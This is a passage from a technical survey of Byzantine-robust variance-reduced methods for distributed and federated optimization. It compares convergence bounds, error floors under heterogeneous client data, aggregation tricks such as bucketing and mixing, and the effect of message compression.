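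5. The server applies a robust aggregator to the n messages to get F_{t+1}.

At the end, the server returns a randomly chosen model from the run, because the theorem bounds the average squared gradient over all rounds.

In step 4, all honest clients add their gradient differences to the same vector F_t, so their messages in an ordinary round differ only by the latest gradient differences. If the clients have identical data, the messages' mean squared distance from their average is at most ℓ²‖x_{t+1} − x_t‖²/b. If each client instead built on its own previous estimate, as in SARAH, the clients' accumulated errors would push their messages apart. When the coin lands heads, honest clients with identical data all send the same vector, so the aggregator returns the exact gradient and removes any error that attackers have built up.

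The disadvantage is that attackers have influenced F_t. Honest clients carry this influence forward in their own messages until the next full-gradient round, which is 1/p rounds away on average.

Byz-VR-MARINA is permutation-invariant, because shuffling the clients' gradient computations in any round does not change the result. Karimireddy and colleagues proved a lower bound of order δσ²/μ on the error of permutation-invariant methods, yet Byz-VR-MARINA converges to any accuracy when clients hold the same data. Gorbunov and colleagues explain that the bound assumes noise of constant size, whereas their method reduces the noise to zero. In the example used to prove the bound, rare spikes in the honest gradients make two problems look alike. But every sample gradient in that example has the same slope μ, so the spikes cancel in each gradient difference. In a full-gradient round, the honest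 majority reports the true gradient exactly.

### Why bias does less harm in the proof

The proof for identical data tracks the mean squared error a_t of the aggregate F_t and the mean squared length s_t² of the step from x_t to x_{t+1}. The constants below follow from κ-robustness and are slightly smaller than those of Gorbunov and colleagues.

The first ingredient is a more precise form of the earlier descent inequality:

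$$\mathbb{E}f(x_{t+1})\le\mathbb{E}f(x_t)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\|\nabla f(x_t)\|^2+\frac{\gamma}{2}\,a_t-\Big(\frac{1}{2\gamma}-\frac L2\Big)s_t^2.$$

The simpler version left out the last term, which accounts for the additional decrease in the loss that a step of a given length guarantees.

The second ingredient tracks the error from one round to the next:

$$a_{t+1}\le\Big(1-\frac p2\Big)a_t+(1-p)\Big(\frac{3}{2G}+\frac{3\kappa}{p}\Big)\frac{\ell^2}{b}\,s_t^2.$$

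The 1/G term comes from the honest clients' sampling errors. These are independent, so averaging over G clients reduces them, and only their squares add up over time. The κ term comes from the aggregator's errors. Attackers can make these point in the same direction round after round, so their lengths may add up until the next full gradient, which explains the additional factor of 1/p.

The third step adds the two inequalities, with weight γ/p on the second. The terms in a_t cancel, and for Φ_t = f(x_t) − f* + (γ/p)‖F_t − ∇f(x_t)‖² this leaves

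$$\mathbb{E}\Phi_{t+1}\le\mathbb{E}\Phi_t-\frac\gamma2\,\mathbb{E}\|\nabla f(x_t)\|^2-\frac{1}{2\gamma}\big(1-L\gamma-A\gamma^2\big)s_t^2,\qquad A=\frac{(1-p)\,\ell^2}{pb}\Big(\frac3G+\frac{6\kappa}{p}\Big).$$

If γ is at most 1/(L + √A), the last bracket is not negative, so we can drop the step term. Summing over all T rounds then shows that the average squared gradient is at most 2Δ/(γT), where Δ is again the initial gap between the loss and its lowest value.

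The proof never uses the expected value of F_t. The only property of the aggregator it uses is that the squared error is proportional to the squared step, and the extra decrease from the same step offsets that error. Byrd-SAGA's proof had no such term to offset the corresponding error, which had a weight of 2γ/μ.

If the loss also satisfies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, Φ_t shrinks by a factor of 1 − γμ per round (with a slightly different weight and step size), so the method converges geometrically. When clients hold different data, an error floor remains, which the next section covers.

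### Variance reduction without full gradients

Clients cannot compute a full gradient if their data arrive as a stream. Momentum-based variance reduction (MVR), also known as STORM, avoids full gradients altogether. Each client computes

$$v_{i,t}=g_i(x_t)+(1-\eta)\big(v_{i,t-1}-g_i(x_{t-1})\big),$$

using the same batch for both stochastic gradients. With η = 1 this is the plain gradient, and with η = 0 it is SARAH without restarts. It also equals worker momentum plus the correction (1 − η)(g_i(x_t) − g_i(x_{t−1})), which updates the old average for the latest move of the model and so removes the lag. Li and colleagues describe the corrected estimate as unbiased given the current model, but it is unbiased only on average over many runs, since the current model depends on the previous estimate.

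In each round, the old error shrinks by a factor of 1 − η, and the client adds a share η of fresh sampling noise plus the noise of the gradient difference. If the last two are uncorrelated and η is small, the variance settles near

$$\frac{1}{2b}\Big(\eta\,\sigma^2+\frac{\ell^2s^2}{\eta}\Big).$$

With worker momentum, the squared lag was about L²s²/η² for small η, so MVR can use a much longer memory before the model's movement does harm. The table extends the earlier momentum example, in which σ = 1 and every step changes the true gradient by 0.01. For MVR, the noise in each gradient difference also has a standard deviation of 0.01.

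| η | Momentum: variance plus squared lag | MVR: variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.177 | 0.177 |
| 0.1 | 0.061 | 0.053 |
| 0.03 | 0.120 | 0.017 |
| 0.01 | 0.985 | 0.010 |
| 0.003 | 11.0 | 0.018 |

With the best η for each, the error is about 0.054 for momentum and 0.010 for MVR. The relative difference is smaller under attack because MVR's movement error is random and spreads out the honest messages, whereas momentum's lag is the same for all clients with identical data. With the trimmed mean and 20 Byzantine clients among 70, κ is about 6.7, and the lowest value of squared lag plus κ times the variance is 0.19 for momentum and 0.07 for MVR.

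Shorter steps increase MVR's advantage over momentum. When s falls by a factor of 1,000, the best error falls by a factor of about 100 for momentum and 1,000 for MVR. But if η stays fixed, some noise remains even when the model stops moving, exactly as with momentum, so MVR is variance reduction in the narrow sense only if η goes to zero.

Karimireddy and colleagues combined MVR with robust aggregation. For identical data, a step size proportional to T^(−1/3) and an η of order L²γ², their guarantee, with κ in place of cδ, is

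$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla f(x_t)\|^2\ \lesssim\ \left(\frac{L\sigma\sqrt{\kappa+1/n}}{T}\right)^{2/3}.$$

The bound for worker momentum falls only as T^(−1/2). To halve the gradient's length at high accuracy, MVR needs 8 times as many rounds and momentum 16 times as many. With MVR, each client stores its own estimate and the previous model. Unlike in Byz-VR-MARINA, attackers can affect an honest client's estimate only through the models at which it computes gradients.

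Li and colleagues extend this approach to clients with different data and compressed messages. Their Byz-VR-DM21 first computes the MVR estimate and then passes it through a second running average, as Byz-DM21 does with ordinary momentum. It needs neither full gradients nor large batches. Without compression, and leaving out smoothness constants, the number of rounds needed for a gradient of length ε is, to leading order,

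$$\frac{\sigma}{\varepsilon^3}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\kappa+1}{G}}+\kappa+1\right).$$

Byz-DM21 without the correction needs a number of rounds of order 1/ε⁴. The new bound depends on κ + 1 where the MVR bound has √(κ + 1/n), so it barely improves with more clients, even when nobody attacks. The reason is that the proof also counts each client's own error, not only the error of their average. (A corollary in the paper has another factor of √G, which does not follow from the theorem.)

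The correction helps less under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition. Both versions need a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε to reach an excess loss of ε, and the correction removes only a factor of √(κ + 1) from the main term. Byz-VR-MARINA needs a number of rounds proportional to log(1/ε) when clients hold the same data, because its full gradients eliminate the noise. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (Malinovskii, 2026) analyses Byz-VR-MARINA without full-batch gradients.

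### Rounds needed for a given accuracy

The table compares the three main bounds for non-convex losses when all clients have the same data. Accuracy ε means that the mean squared length of the gradient is at most ε². The formulas leave out numerical constants, smoothness constants and the initial loss. The values are for σ = 1, κ = 0.1, 100 clients, 1,000 samples and a batch size of 1.

| Method | Order of the number of rounds | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
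|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker momentum | 1/ε² + σ²(κ + 1/n)/(bε⁴) | 1,200 | 1.1 × 10⁷ | 1.1 × 10¹¹ |
| MVR | 1/ε² + σ√(κ + 1/n)/(√b ε³) | 430 | 3.4 × 10⁵ | 3.3 × 10⁸ |
| Byz-VR-MARINA | (1 + √(κm²/b³ + m/(b²n)))/ε² | 32,000 | 3.2 × 10⁶ | 3.2 × 10⁸ |

MVR has the best bound at the two lower accuracies. Byz-VR-MARINA has a better bound than momentum once ε is below about 0.019, but it overtakes MVR only at about 0.001, where the two are nearly equal. The size of the dataset makes its bound large, but the bound does not depend on σ, so the method has an advantage only when very small gradients are required. When κ is much larger than 1/n, it overtakes MVR at roughly ε = σb/m, which is the sampling noise multiplied by the fraction of the dataset in one batch.

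Larger batches therefore favour Byz-VR-MARINA. With b = 32, the crossover with MVR moves to about 0.034. At ε = 0.01, Byz-VR-MARINA then needs about 27,000 rounds, compared with about 69,000 for MVR and 354,000 for momentum.

A coefficient of κ = 0.1 is optimistic. No aggregation rule can have κ below δ/(1 − 2δ), where δ is the Byzantine share of clients, so κ = 0.1 requires a share of at most one twelfth. The trimmed mean's proven coefficient is 0.06 with one Byzantine client among 100 and 0.13 with two. At κ = 0.1, the leading term for Byz-VR-DM21 is about 3.6 times that for MVR.

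### Counting gradients instead of rounds

The number of rounds measures communication, but the methods also differ in how many gradients each client computes per round. Momentum takes b gradients, and MVR takes 2b because it evaluates each sample at two models. Byz-VR-MARINA takes 2b in an ordinary round and m in a full-gradient round. Gorbunov and colleagues set p = b/m so that the full gradients require no more computation on average than ordinary minibatches would, which gives an average of almost 3b gradients per round. In the example with b = 1 and ε = 0.001, Byz-VR-MARINA needs slightly fewer rounds than MVR, but each client computes more gradients, about 9.5 × 10⁸ compared with 6.7 × 10⁸.

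A simpler alternative, when clients have identical data, is to send full gradients in every round. All honest messages then agree, attackers have no influence, and the number of rounds is of order 1/ε². The table compares this with three settings of Byz-VR-MARINA, using the same bound for general p. All values except the gradients per round are multiples of 1/ε².

| p | b | Rounds | Gradients per client and round | Total gradients per client |
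|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (always full gradients) | – | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 317 | 3 | 951 |
| 0.025 | 1 | 13.7 | 27 | 368 |
| 0.032 | 32 | 2.75 | 94 | 258 |

With single samples and p = b/m, the guarantee requires almost as many gradients as full-gradient training and over 300 times as many rounds. With the constants from the proof above, the total in the second row would be about 2,300, more than twice the total for full-gradient training.

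The cause is the κ term. Without attackers, the same setting would need about 4.2 rounds instead of 317, because honest clients' errors partly cancel between full gradients. Attackers can prevent this cancellation for 1,000 rounds on average. More frequent full gradients shorten this period, and larger batches reduce the spread in which attackers hide, so both reduce the total computation in the table even though each round requires more. With p = b/m, the total is roughly 3(b + m√(κ/b)), which is smallest at b = (m√κ/2)^(2/3), or about 29 here.

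A larger κ makes Byz-VR-MARINA compare less favourably with full gradients. For the geometric median with 20 Byzantine clients among 70, κ is 11.1. With 1,000 samples and p = b/m, the bound for Byz-VR-MARINA then exceeds the bound for full gradients at every batch size below m. Both bounds are worst-case guarantees, and actual attacks may fall far short of keeping every error aligned.

### The stronger smoothness assumption

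For momentum, the theorem requires only that the average loss f is smooth. Recursive estimators also require that the gradients of individual samples change little over a short step, since otherwise the same sample would not give similar noise at two nearby models.

Methods make different assumptions about the smoothness of the samples' losses. The constant ℓ of Gorbunov and colleagues measures only how much a sample's gradient change differs, on average over samples, from the full gradient's change. Li and colleagues require a single Lipschitz constant that holds for every sample of a client. Suppose a model has one parameter and a client holds 1,000 samples. One sample has a quadratic loss with curvature 1,000, and the others have linear losses. Then L is 1, ℓ is about 32, and the constant of Li and colleagues is 1,000.

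These constants, which the formulas in the comparison omit, can reverse the ranking. With L = ℓ = 1, MVR needs fewer rounds than momentum whenever ε is below about 0.33. If ℓ = 32 replaces L in the MVR bound, ε must be below about 0.01 for MVR to need fewer rounds.

A client can lower ℓ with importance sampling. It draws sample j with a probability proportional to the sample's smoothness constant L_j, then multiplies the gradient difference by L̄/L_j, where L̄ is the average constant. This rescaling keeps the estimate of the full gradient's change unbiased. According to Gorbunov and colleagues, uniform sampling can make ℓ² up to m times larger. In the example, importance sampling always selects the one curved sample, so the gradient differences are exact.

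Sampling cannot help if the individual losses have kinks. Take the loss |x − a| with a uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The average loss is smooth on this interval, with L = 2, but each sample's gradient jumps from −1 to +1 at x = a. A step of length s crosses the jump with probability s, so the mean squared change in a sample's gradient is 4s. For s = 0.01 this is 0.04, a hundred times what a Lipschitz constant of 2 would allow. The variance of the gradient difference therefore decreases in proportion to s instead of s², and the argument for the faster rate no longer holds.

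### Lower bounds on speed

Arjevani and colleagues proved the standard lower bounds for non-convex training without attackers. If we assume only that f is smooth and the noise has bounded variance, the number of stochastic gradients must grow as 1/ε⁴ in the worst case. If the samples' gradients are also smooth in the mean-square sense, the bound drops to 1/ε³. Karimireddy and colleagues note that their MVR rate matches the lower bound when δ = 0. They must mean the second bound, although their main text lists only the smoothness of f as an assumption.

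Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, add attackers. They count one query each time every honest client computes one stochastic gradient, and ask how many queries a method needs if all it knows about the aggregator is its coefficient κ. For non-convex losses, the number is at least of order

$$\frac{L\Delta\kappa\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^4}+\frac{L\Delta\sigma^2}{G\varepsilon^4}+\frac{L\Delta}{\varepsilon^2},$$

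where ε is the error on top of any floor caused by differences in the clients' data. This has the same form as the momentum bound in the comparison above. Shi and colleagues also give a method that reaches it up to logarithmic factors.

A one-parameter problem shows where the κ term comes from. Suppose the gradient at the starting point is 2ε. After K queries, each honest client can average its gradients to a variance of σ²/K, and a κ-robust aggregator can then have a squared error of about κσ²/K. As long as this exceeds (2ε)², the aggregator may return zero, and the model never leaves its starting point. The method therefore needs at least about κσ²/(4ε²) queries. Adding clients does not help, because it does not bring the honest messages closer together. In the non-convex proof, the coordinates of the loss form a chain of order 1/ε² links, and a method has to overcome the noise at each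 link before it can find the next one.

For strongly convex losses, the lower bound is of order κσ²/ε² + σ²/(Gε²) + √(L/μ). The guarantee for Shi and colleagues' method for this case matches the bound's dependence on ε, κ and G, but its noise terms are larger by a curvature-dependent factor of (L/μ)^(3/2). Shi and colleagues nevertheless describe the method as optimal up to logarithmic factors.

These bounds are for the worst aggregator with a given κ, so a particular rule can do better. Alistarh and colleagues (2018) considered the best aggregator that ignores clients' identities, and also assumed that stochastic gradients are bounded. Their lower bound for strongly convex losses has δ²σ²/ε² in place of κσ²/ε². The square of δ also appeared in the earlier example of honest vectors with a maximum length.

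The 1/ε³ rates are consistent with the analysis of Shi and colleagues, which covers only methods that send sums of past gradients with non-negative weights and draw a fresh sample for each gradient. That includes minibatches and momentum but not SARAH, PAGE and MVR, because these evaluate the same sample at two models and subtract one gradient from the other.

For finite datasets, Byz-VR-MARINA recovers the optimal rate of PAGE when there are no attackers and the server uses the plain mean. Its bound also contains the term √κ·m/b^(3/2), which dominates once κ exceeds b/(mn), or 0.00001 in the example with single samples. Neither the match with PAGE nor the lower bound of Shi and colleagues, which excludes recursive estimators, shows whether this term is necessary.

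## What error remains when clients hold different data?

Variance reduction brings each honest client's message closer to that client's own full gradient. When clients hold different data, these full gradients still differ, and attackers can send harmful messages that pass for honest differences.

Suppose every honest client computes its full gradient in every round, so that there is no sampling noise at all. The honest messages then have a spread of up to ζ², and a κ-robust aggregator can miss the true gradient by a squared error of κζ². Putting this error into the earlier descent inequality and averaging over T rounds gives, for γ ≤ 1/L,

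$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\|\nabla f(x_t)\|^2\ \le\ \frac{2\Delta}{\gamma T}+\kappa\zeta^2.$$

The first term goes to zero as training continues, but the second does not depend on T. Allouah and colleagues prove a similar bound, with an error floor of 4κζ², for the model at which the aggregate had the smallest norm, which the server can identify.

The benefit of variance reduction therefore depends on the size of σ² relative to ζ². In the first section's example with three clients, σ² was 1 and ζ² was about 2.67, so removing all the sampling noise lowers the bound on the aggregator's squared error by 27%, and the corresponding bound on distance by only 15%. If the clients instead each draw m samples from the same population, ζ² is roughly σ²/m, and nearly all of the spread between single-sample gradients is noise that a client can remove.

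### Why no algorithm can remove the floor

A Byzantine client can behave exactly like an honest client with unusual data. Take ten clients, two of them Byzantine, and a model with one parameter. Eight clients report gradients of the loss x²/2, and the other two report gradients of (x − 1)²/2. Two situations fit these reports equally well:

1. The two unusual clients are Byzantine. The honest objective is x²/2, with its minimum at 0.
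2. The two unusual clients are honest, and two of the other eight are Byzantine but act as if their loss were x²/2. The honest objective averages six copies of x²/2 and two of (x − 1)²/2, so its minimum is at 0.25.

The server receives the same messages from the same clients in both situations, so any algorithm must return the same model. The best compromise is x = 0.125, where the squared gradient is about 0.0156 in both situations, because any other model has a larger squared gradient in one of them.

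In the second situation, the honest gradients have a spread of ζ² = 0.1875 at every x. Repeating the calculation for a general Byzantine share δ shows that, in at least one of the situations, every algorithm has an expected squared gradient of at least

$$\frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\cdot\frac{\zeta^2}{4}.$$

The first factor is also the lowest κ any aggregator can have. For losses of curvature μ, the excess loss is at least δζ²/(8(1 − 2δ)μ).

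*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proves that every optimisation algorithm fails to reach the optimum on some set of n loss functions. At least (1 − δ)n of these functions belong to honest clients, and these are 1-smooth and μ-strongly convex, with heterogeneity of at most ζ². At the algorithm's output, the expected squared gradient is at least of order δζ², and the expected excess loss is at least of order δζ²/μ. Allouah and colleagues restate the result for smooth losses in general. No algorithm can guarantee a squared gradient of smaller order than δζ² for every collection of smooth losses with heterogeneity ζ².

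The bound holds for any number of rounds and any amount of computation per round. It also holds for strongly convex losses, since the losses in the example are parabolas. Unlike the earlier lower bound of order δσ²/μ, this one also covers methods that track which client sent each message. The same two clients are unusual in every round of both situations, so past messages cannot be used to tell the situations apart.

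The server could do better if it knew independently what honest data look like. Karimireddy and colleagues cite methods that overcome differences between clients when the server holds the whole training set, as in parallel training on a public cloud. In federated learning, the server normally has no such data.

Attackers can exploit differences between clients' data without inventing any data. In the mimic attack of Karimireddy and colleagues, all Byzantine clients copy the messages of one honest client, which gives that client's data too much weight. The test had 20 honest clients and 5 Byzantine clients, and the MNIST digits were sorted by class before being divided among the honest clients. Accuracy fell to 37% with Krum, 64% with the coordinate-wise median and 79% with the geometric median. The plain mean reached 93%, because a copied message is never large enough to damage an average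 much. When the clients had identically distributed data, all the rules reached at least 90%.

### Why Byz-VR-MARINA has a higher guaranteed floor

Some variance-reduced methods have a worse guarantee on heterogeneous data than simple momentum. In a comparison by Gorbunov and colleagues, the guarantee for worker momentum leaves a squared gradient norm of order κζ². For their own method, Byz-VR-MARINA, run without compression, the remaining error is m/b times as large, where m is the number of samples per client and b is the batch size. With 1,000 samples per client and batches of 32, that is a factor of about 31.

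This factor is 1/p, where p = b/m is the probability of a full-gradient round. In all other rounds, every honest client adds its latest gradient difference to the shared aggregate F_t. Rammal, Gruntkowska and colleagues (2024), in *Communication Compression for Byzantine Robust Learning*, avoid passing on the attackers' influence on F_t by letting each client add the difference to its own previous estimate:

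$$v_{i,t+1}=v_{i,t}+\frac1b\sum_{k=1}^{b}\big(\nabla f_{i,j_k}(x_{t+1})-\nabla f_{i,j_k}(x_t)\big).$$

As with MVR, attackers can then affect an honest client's estimate only through the models at which it computes gradients. The server still makes an aggregation error in each round, but that error no longer enters the next round's messages. Rammal and colleagues analyse two methods of this type, Byz-VR-MARINA 2.0 and Byz-DASHA-PAGE, which differ only in how they compress messages. Neither method's floor contains the factor m/b.

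Byz-VR-DM21, the method of Li and colleagues that adds a second running average to MVR, also keeps a separate estimate at each client. It needs no full gradients, so p does not appear in its guarantee. Its error floor is 32κζ² once the sampling noise has gone.

The table lists the proven floors for the squared gradient, with cδ converted to κ/2 where necessary. The last column is for 100 clients, 10 of them Byzantine, with the trimmed mean (κ ≈ 0.84), 1,000 samples per client and batches of 32.

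| Method | Proven floor | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full gradients in every round | 4κζ² | 3.4ζ² |
| Worker momentum | 36κζ² | 30ζ² |
| Byz-VR-MARINA | 12κζ²·m/b | 316ζ² |
| Byz-VR-MARINA 2.0, Byz-DASHA-PAGE | (4κ + √(4κ/G))ζ² | 3.6ζ² |
| Byz-VR-DM21 | 32κζ² | 27ζ² |
| Lower bound from the ten-client example | δζ²/(4(1 − 2δ)) | 0.03ζ² |

The constant for worker momentum comes from a theorem by Allouah and colleagues.

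If all losses are parabolas of equal curvature, honest clients that train only on their own data reach models where the squared gradient of the joint objective averages ζ². All the proven floors in the example are higher than this, so the theorems cannot show that joining the federation is worthwhile there. They describe how the error depends on κ and ζ², but their constants are too loose to predict its size.

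The factor m/b is also a product of the proof. In a full-gradient round, the aggregator can make a squared error of κζ², and this error stays in F_t until the next such round. But an error that persists for 30 rounds does not become 30 times as large. The factor appears if one first averages the honest spread over the coin flip and then separates new errors from old ones with the inequality from the Byrd-SAGA proof, using β = p/2. This multiplies the new error by 1 + 2/p. In a full-gradient round, however, the clients do not use F_t, so there is no old error to separate. Treating the two kinds of round differently gives

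$$a_{t+1}\ \le\ \Big(1-\frac p2\Big)a_t+p\,\kappa\zeta^2+\text{terms proportional to } s_t^2,$$

where a_t is again the mean squared error of the aggregate and s_t² the mean squared step length. The rest of the earlier proof then yields a floor of 2κζ² for a sufficiently small step size, whatever the value of m/b.

Rammal and colleagues trained a classifier with a non-convex penalty on a dataset of phishing websites, with 3 Byzantine clients out of 16 and compressed messages. When clients held different data, Byz-VR-MARINA, which uses the shared aggregate, settled farther from the solution than the two newer methods and fluctuated more. One possible reason is that the aggregator also makes errors between full-gradient rounds, and attackers can align these errors so that they add up in F_t. The errors remain small only if the steps are short enough.

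Separate estimates also improve the guaranteed speed. They let sampling errors build up at each client, which pushes the honest messages apart, but attackers can exploit this spread only within a single round. Without compression, and leaving out constants, the number of rounds for Byz-DASHA-PAGE is of order

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\left(1+\frac{\sqrt m}{b}\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac1G}+\sqrt\kappa\Big)\right).$$

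In the previous section's example with single samples, κ = 0.1 and m = 1,000, this is about 14/ε², compared with 317/ε² for Byz-VR-MARINA. Each client computes about 43/ε² gradients, whereas sending full gradients in every round would take 1,000/ε². Even for the geometric median with 20 Byzantine clients among 70, where Byz-VR-MARINA's bound was worse than the full-gradient bound, the total is only about 330/ε².

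### Averaging across clients before aggregation

A client cannot reduce ζ², since it sees only its own data, but the server can reduce the effect of ζ² by averaging messages from different clients before it applies the robust aggregator. Averaging brings the honest messages closer together while keeping their mean the same or nearly so. It reduces the effect of both sampling noise and differences between clients' data, but removes neither. SAGA or a recursive estimator can remove the sampling noise, so either works well in combination with averaging.

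*Byzantine-Robust Variance-Reduced Federated Learning over Distributed Non-i.i.d. Data* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2020) combines SAGA with resampling. Honest clients send SAGA-corrected gradients. The server then forms n new messages, each the average of s randomly chosen received ones, using no received message more than s times. It takes the geometric median of the new messages.

When a new message is made only from honest ones, resampling multiplies the spread by d = (n − 1)/(sn − 1), which is close to 1/s. In an example by Peng and colleagues, five honest messages have a variance of 8, and the four uncontaminated pair averages have a variance of 5.

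The disadvantage is that each Byzantine message can contaminate up to s new ones. The effective Byzantine share rises from δ to as much as sδ, so the theorem requires δ < 1/(2s). For pairs, this means that fewer than a quarter of the clients can be Byzantine. The geometric median's factor C becomes

$$C_s=\frac{2-2s\delta}{1-2s\delta}.$$

The next table gives the bounds on the squared error of the geometric median for 30 clients, 3 of them Byzantine, with s = 2. The SAGA row applies once the stored gradients are accurate.

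| Honest clients send | Without resampling | With resampling |
|---|---|---|
| Plain stochastic gradients | 5.06σ² + 5.06ζ² | 3.63σ² + 3.50ζ² |
| SAGA-corrected gradients | 5.06ζ² | 3.50ζ² |

With 6 Byzantine clients instead of 3, the coefficient of ζ² is 7.1 without resampling and 17.7 with it. For this total number of clients, pairing improves the bound only when fewer than about 15% are Byzantine.

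In practice, resampling also helped at higher Byzantine shares. Peng and colleagues divided MNIST among 30 clients so that each client held one digit and three clients held each digit. The six clients that held two of the digits were Byzantine and copied an honest client, so no method could exceed 80% accuracy. SAGA with resampling reached about 73%. Resampling without SAGA did worse, and SAGA without resampling performed poorly. Resampling in groups of three and four also worked against this attack, although a Byzantine share of one fifth is above the limit for both group sizes.

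Bucketing, the grouping step in BR-LSVRG, has the same purpose, but it uses each message once and passes only about n/s averages to the aggregator. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that bucketing divides the expected squared distance between honest vectors by s, while the Byzantine share grows to at most sδ. An earlier version of their paper used resampling, which performed equally well.

Averaging also prevents median-type rules from ignoring part of the honest data. In the earlier example of honest clients that send +1 or −1 with equal probability, about half of all random pairs average 0, a quarter average +1 and a quarter average −1. With many clients, the median of these averages is therefore 0, the true mean.

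In the mimic experiment above, pairing raised accuracy from 37% to 53% for Krum, from 64% to 79% for the coordinate-wise median and from 79% to 91% for the geometric median. Karimireddy and colleagues also tested the rules without attackers on MNIST data split by class among 20 clients, with unequal class sizes. The coordinate-wise median reached 80% without bucketing and 96% with it. Larger batches, which can fix similar failures on identically distributed data, do not help when the clients' full gradients differ.

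Nearest neighbour mixing, which averages each message with those closest to it, does not increase the Byzantine share, because at most δn of the n mixed messages belong to Byzantine clients. An honest client's mixed message can still include Byzantine vectors, but only those closer to its original message than some of the honest vectors they displace. The spread of the honest vectors therefore limits how far the Byzantine ones can shift the average.

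When δ is bounded away from one half, mixing reduces κ to order δ, so the floor κζ² falls to the optimal order δζ², even for Krum and the median-type rules. Allouah and colleagues prove this for every run with full gradients. The guarantee for bucketing holds only on average over the random groups, because an unlucky shuffle can leave the honest averages far apart.

Their MNIST experiment with 17 clients, 4 of them Byzantine, also tested bucketing, which lowered the geometric median's accuracy under the worst attack from 58% to 40%, whereas mixing raised it. Bucketing improved the trimmed mean's accuracy, but only to 43%, compared with 79% for mixing. Splitting 17 messages into pairs leaves nine groups, and attackers can contaminate four of them, almost half. Mixing avoids this but needs the distances between all pairs of messages, so its computation grows with the square of the number of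 clients.

### When differences shrink along with the gradient

The lower bound of order δζ² assumes only that heterogeneity is at most ζ² at every model. A different assumption allows heterogeneity to grow with the length of the true gradient:

$$\frac1G\sum_{i\ \text{honest}}\|\nabla f_i(x)-\nabla f(x)\|^2\ \le\ \zeta^2+\theta\,\|\nabla f(x)\|^2.$$

When θ = 0, the condition is the usual assumption. A positive θ allows some losses that the usual assumption excludes, such as parabolas of different steepness. For example, two clients with losses x²/2 and 3x²/2 have gradients x and 3x. Their average is 2x and their mean squared distance from it is x², so the condition holds with ζ = 0 and θ = 1/4.

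With full gradients and a κ-robust aggregator, the descent inequality now gives a floor of

$$\frac{\kappa\zeta^2}{1-\kappa\theta},\qquad\text{provided that }\kappa\theta<1.$$

If ζ = 0, the floor is zero and training can reach a stationary point despite the attackers. As the gradient shrinks, the honest clients agree more closely, so attackers can deviate less from them without standing out. The ten-client example is consistent with this. In its second situation, the honest gradients at the minimum are 0.25 and −0.75, so ζ cannot be zero.

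The condition κθ < 1 limits how much clients may differ. When a tenth of the clients are Byzantine, the trimmed mean allows θ up to about 1.2. With 20 Byzantine clients among 70, the geometric median allows θ only up to 0.09, which is too small even for the two parabolas.

Karimireddy and colleagues prove a stochastic version for worker momentum. If ζ = 0 and θ is below 1/(60cδ), the average squared gradient goes to zero at the same rate as for identical data, apart from a factor of 1/(1 − 60cδθ). Rammal and colleagues extend the idea to variance-reduced methods. The guarantee for Byz-DASHA-PAGE allows a Byzantine share of order 1/((c + √c)θ), while the guarantee for Byz-VR-MARINA allows a share of order p/(cθ). The factor p has the same origin as m/b in the floor.

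The case ζ = 0 matters for overparameterised models, which have enough parameters to fit the data of all honest clients at once, so those clients' gradients are all zero at the same model. Karimireddy and colleagues consider this case typical of realistic deep learning. The condition can fail when clients label the same input differently, because no single model can then fit both labels. It also fails for small models and usually for models with a penalty on their parameters, since the penalised losses of different clients have different minima.

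Overparameterization also makes variance reduction less necessary. If a model fits every sample, each sample's gradient is zero at that solution, so the noise of a plain stochastic gradient vanishes without correction. Variance reduction can remove the most error when clients hold similar data but their models cannot fit every sample.

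## Does the method survive compression, partial participation and privacy noise?

The guarantees so far mostly assume that every client sends a complete vector in every round. Many federated systems instead compress client messages to save bandwidth, contact only a few clients per round, or add random noise to protect privacy. Variance reduction brings honest messages closer together, but compression and privacy noise make them differ again. If the server samples only a few clients, most of them can be Byzantine.

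### Compression noise

Let d be the number of model parameters. In random sparsification, a client keeps k randomly chosen entries of its vector, multiplies them by d/k and sets the rest to zero. An entry v_j becomes (d/k)v_j with probability k/d and 0 otherwise, so its mean is still v_j and its variance is (d/k − 1)v_j². Adding up all entries gives, for the compressed vector Q(v),

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Q(v)-v\|^2=\omega\,\|v\|^2,\qquad \omega=\frac dk-1.$$

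A client that keeps 10% of its entries has ω = 9, so the variance from compression is nine times the squared length of the message. Variance reduction has no effect on this noise. Two honest clients with identical data and exact full gradients still send different vectors because they keep different entries.

Zhu and Ling (2021), in *BROADCAST*, extended the geometric-median lemma to compressed messages. If M² bounds the mean squared length of a stochastic gradient, an exact geometric median satisfies

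$$\mathbb{E}\,\|z-\nabla f(x)\|^2\ \le\ C^2(\sigma^2+\zeta^2+\omega M^2).$$

Their version has an additional factor of two, which allows for an approximate median.

Without attackers, the server can take the plain mean of the compressed messages, which is unbiased if the messages are. Zhu and Ling show that the server then only has to reduce its step size by a factor of 1 + ω to keep the same error floor as without compression. With the geometric median, however, the floor contains the term 4C²ωM²/μ² at any step size. Correcting the gradients with SAGA before compressing them removes σ² from the floor but leaves a term in ωM².

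This term is pessimistic when clients hold the same data, because SAGA-corrected messages and their compression noise then shrink to zero along with the gradient. But the noise never becomes small relative to the gradient. If all honest clients compress the exact full gradient, the bound on the squared error is C²ω‖∇f(x)‖², and the descent inequality guarantees progress only if C²ω < 1. With 20 Byzantine clients among 70, meeting this condition would require honest clients to keep 92% of the entries in their messages.

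### Compressing differences instead of gradients

BROADCAST, the method of Zhu and Ling, compresses the difference between a client's gradient and a reference vector h_i. The client and the server hold identical copies of h_i, and each round has four steps:

1. The client computes its SAGA-corrected gradient v_i and sends Q(v_i − h_i).
2. The server reconstructs the gradient as h_i + Q(v_i − h_i).
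3. The server takes the geometric median of all reconstructed gradients and updates the model.
4. The client and the server both add βQ(v_i − h_i) to h_i, where β is a small weight.

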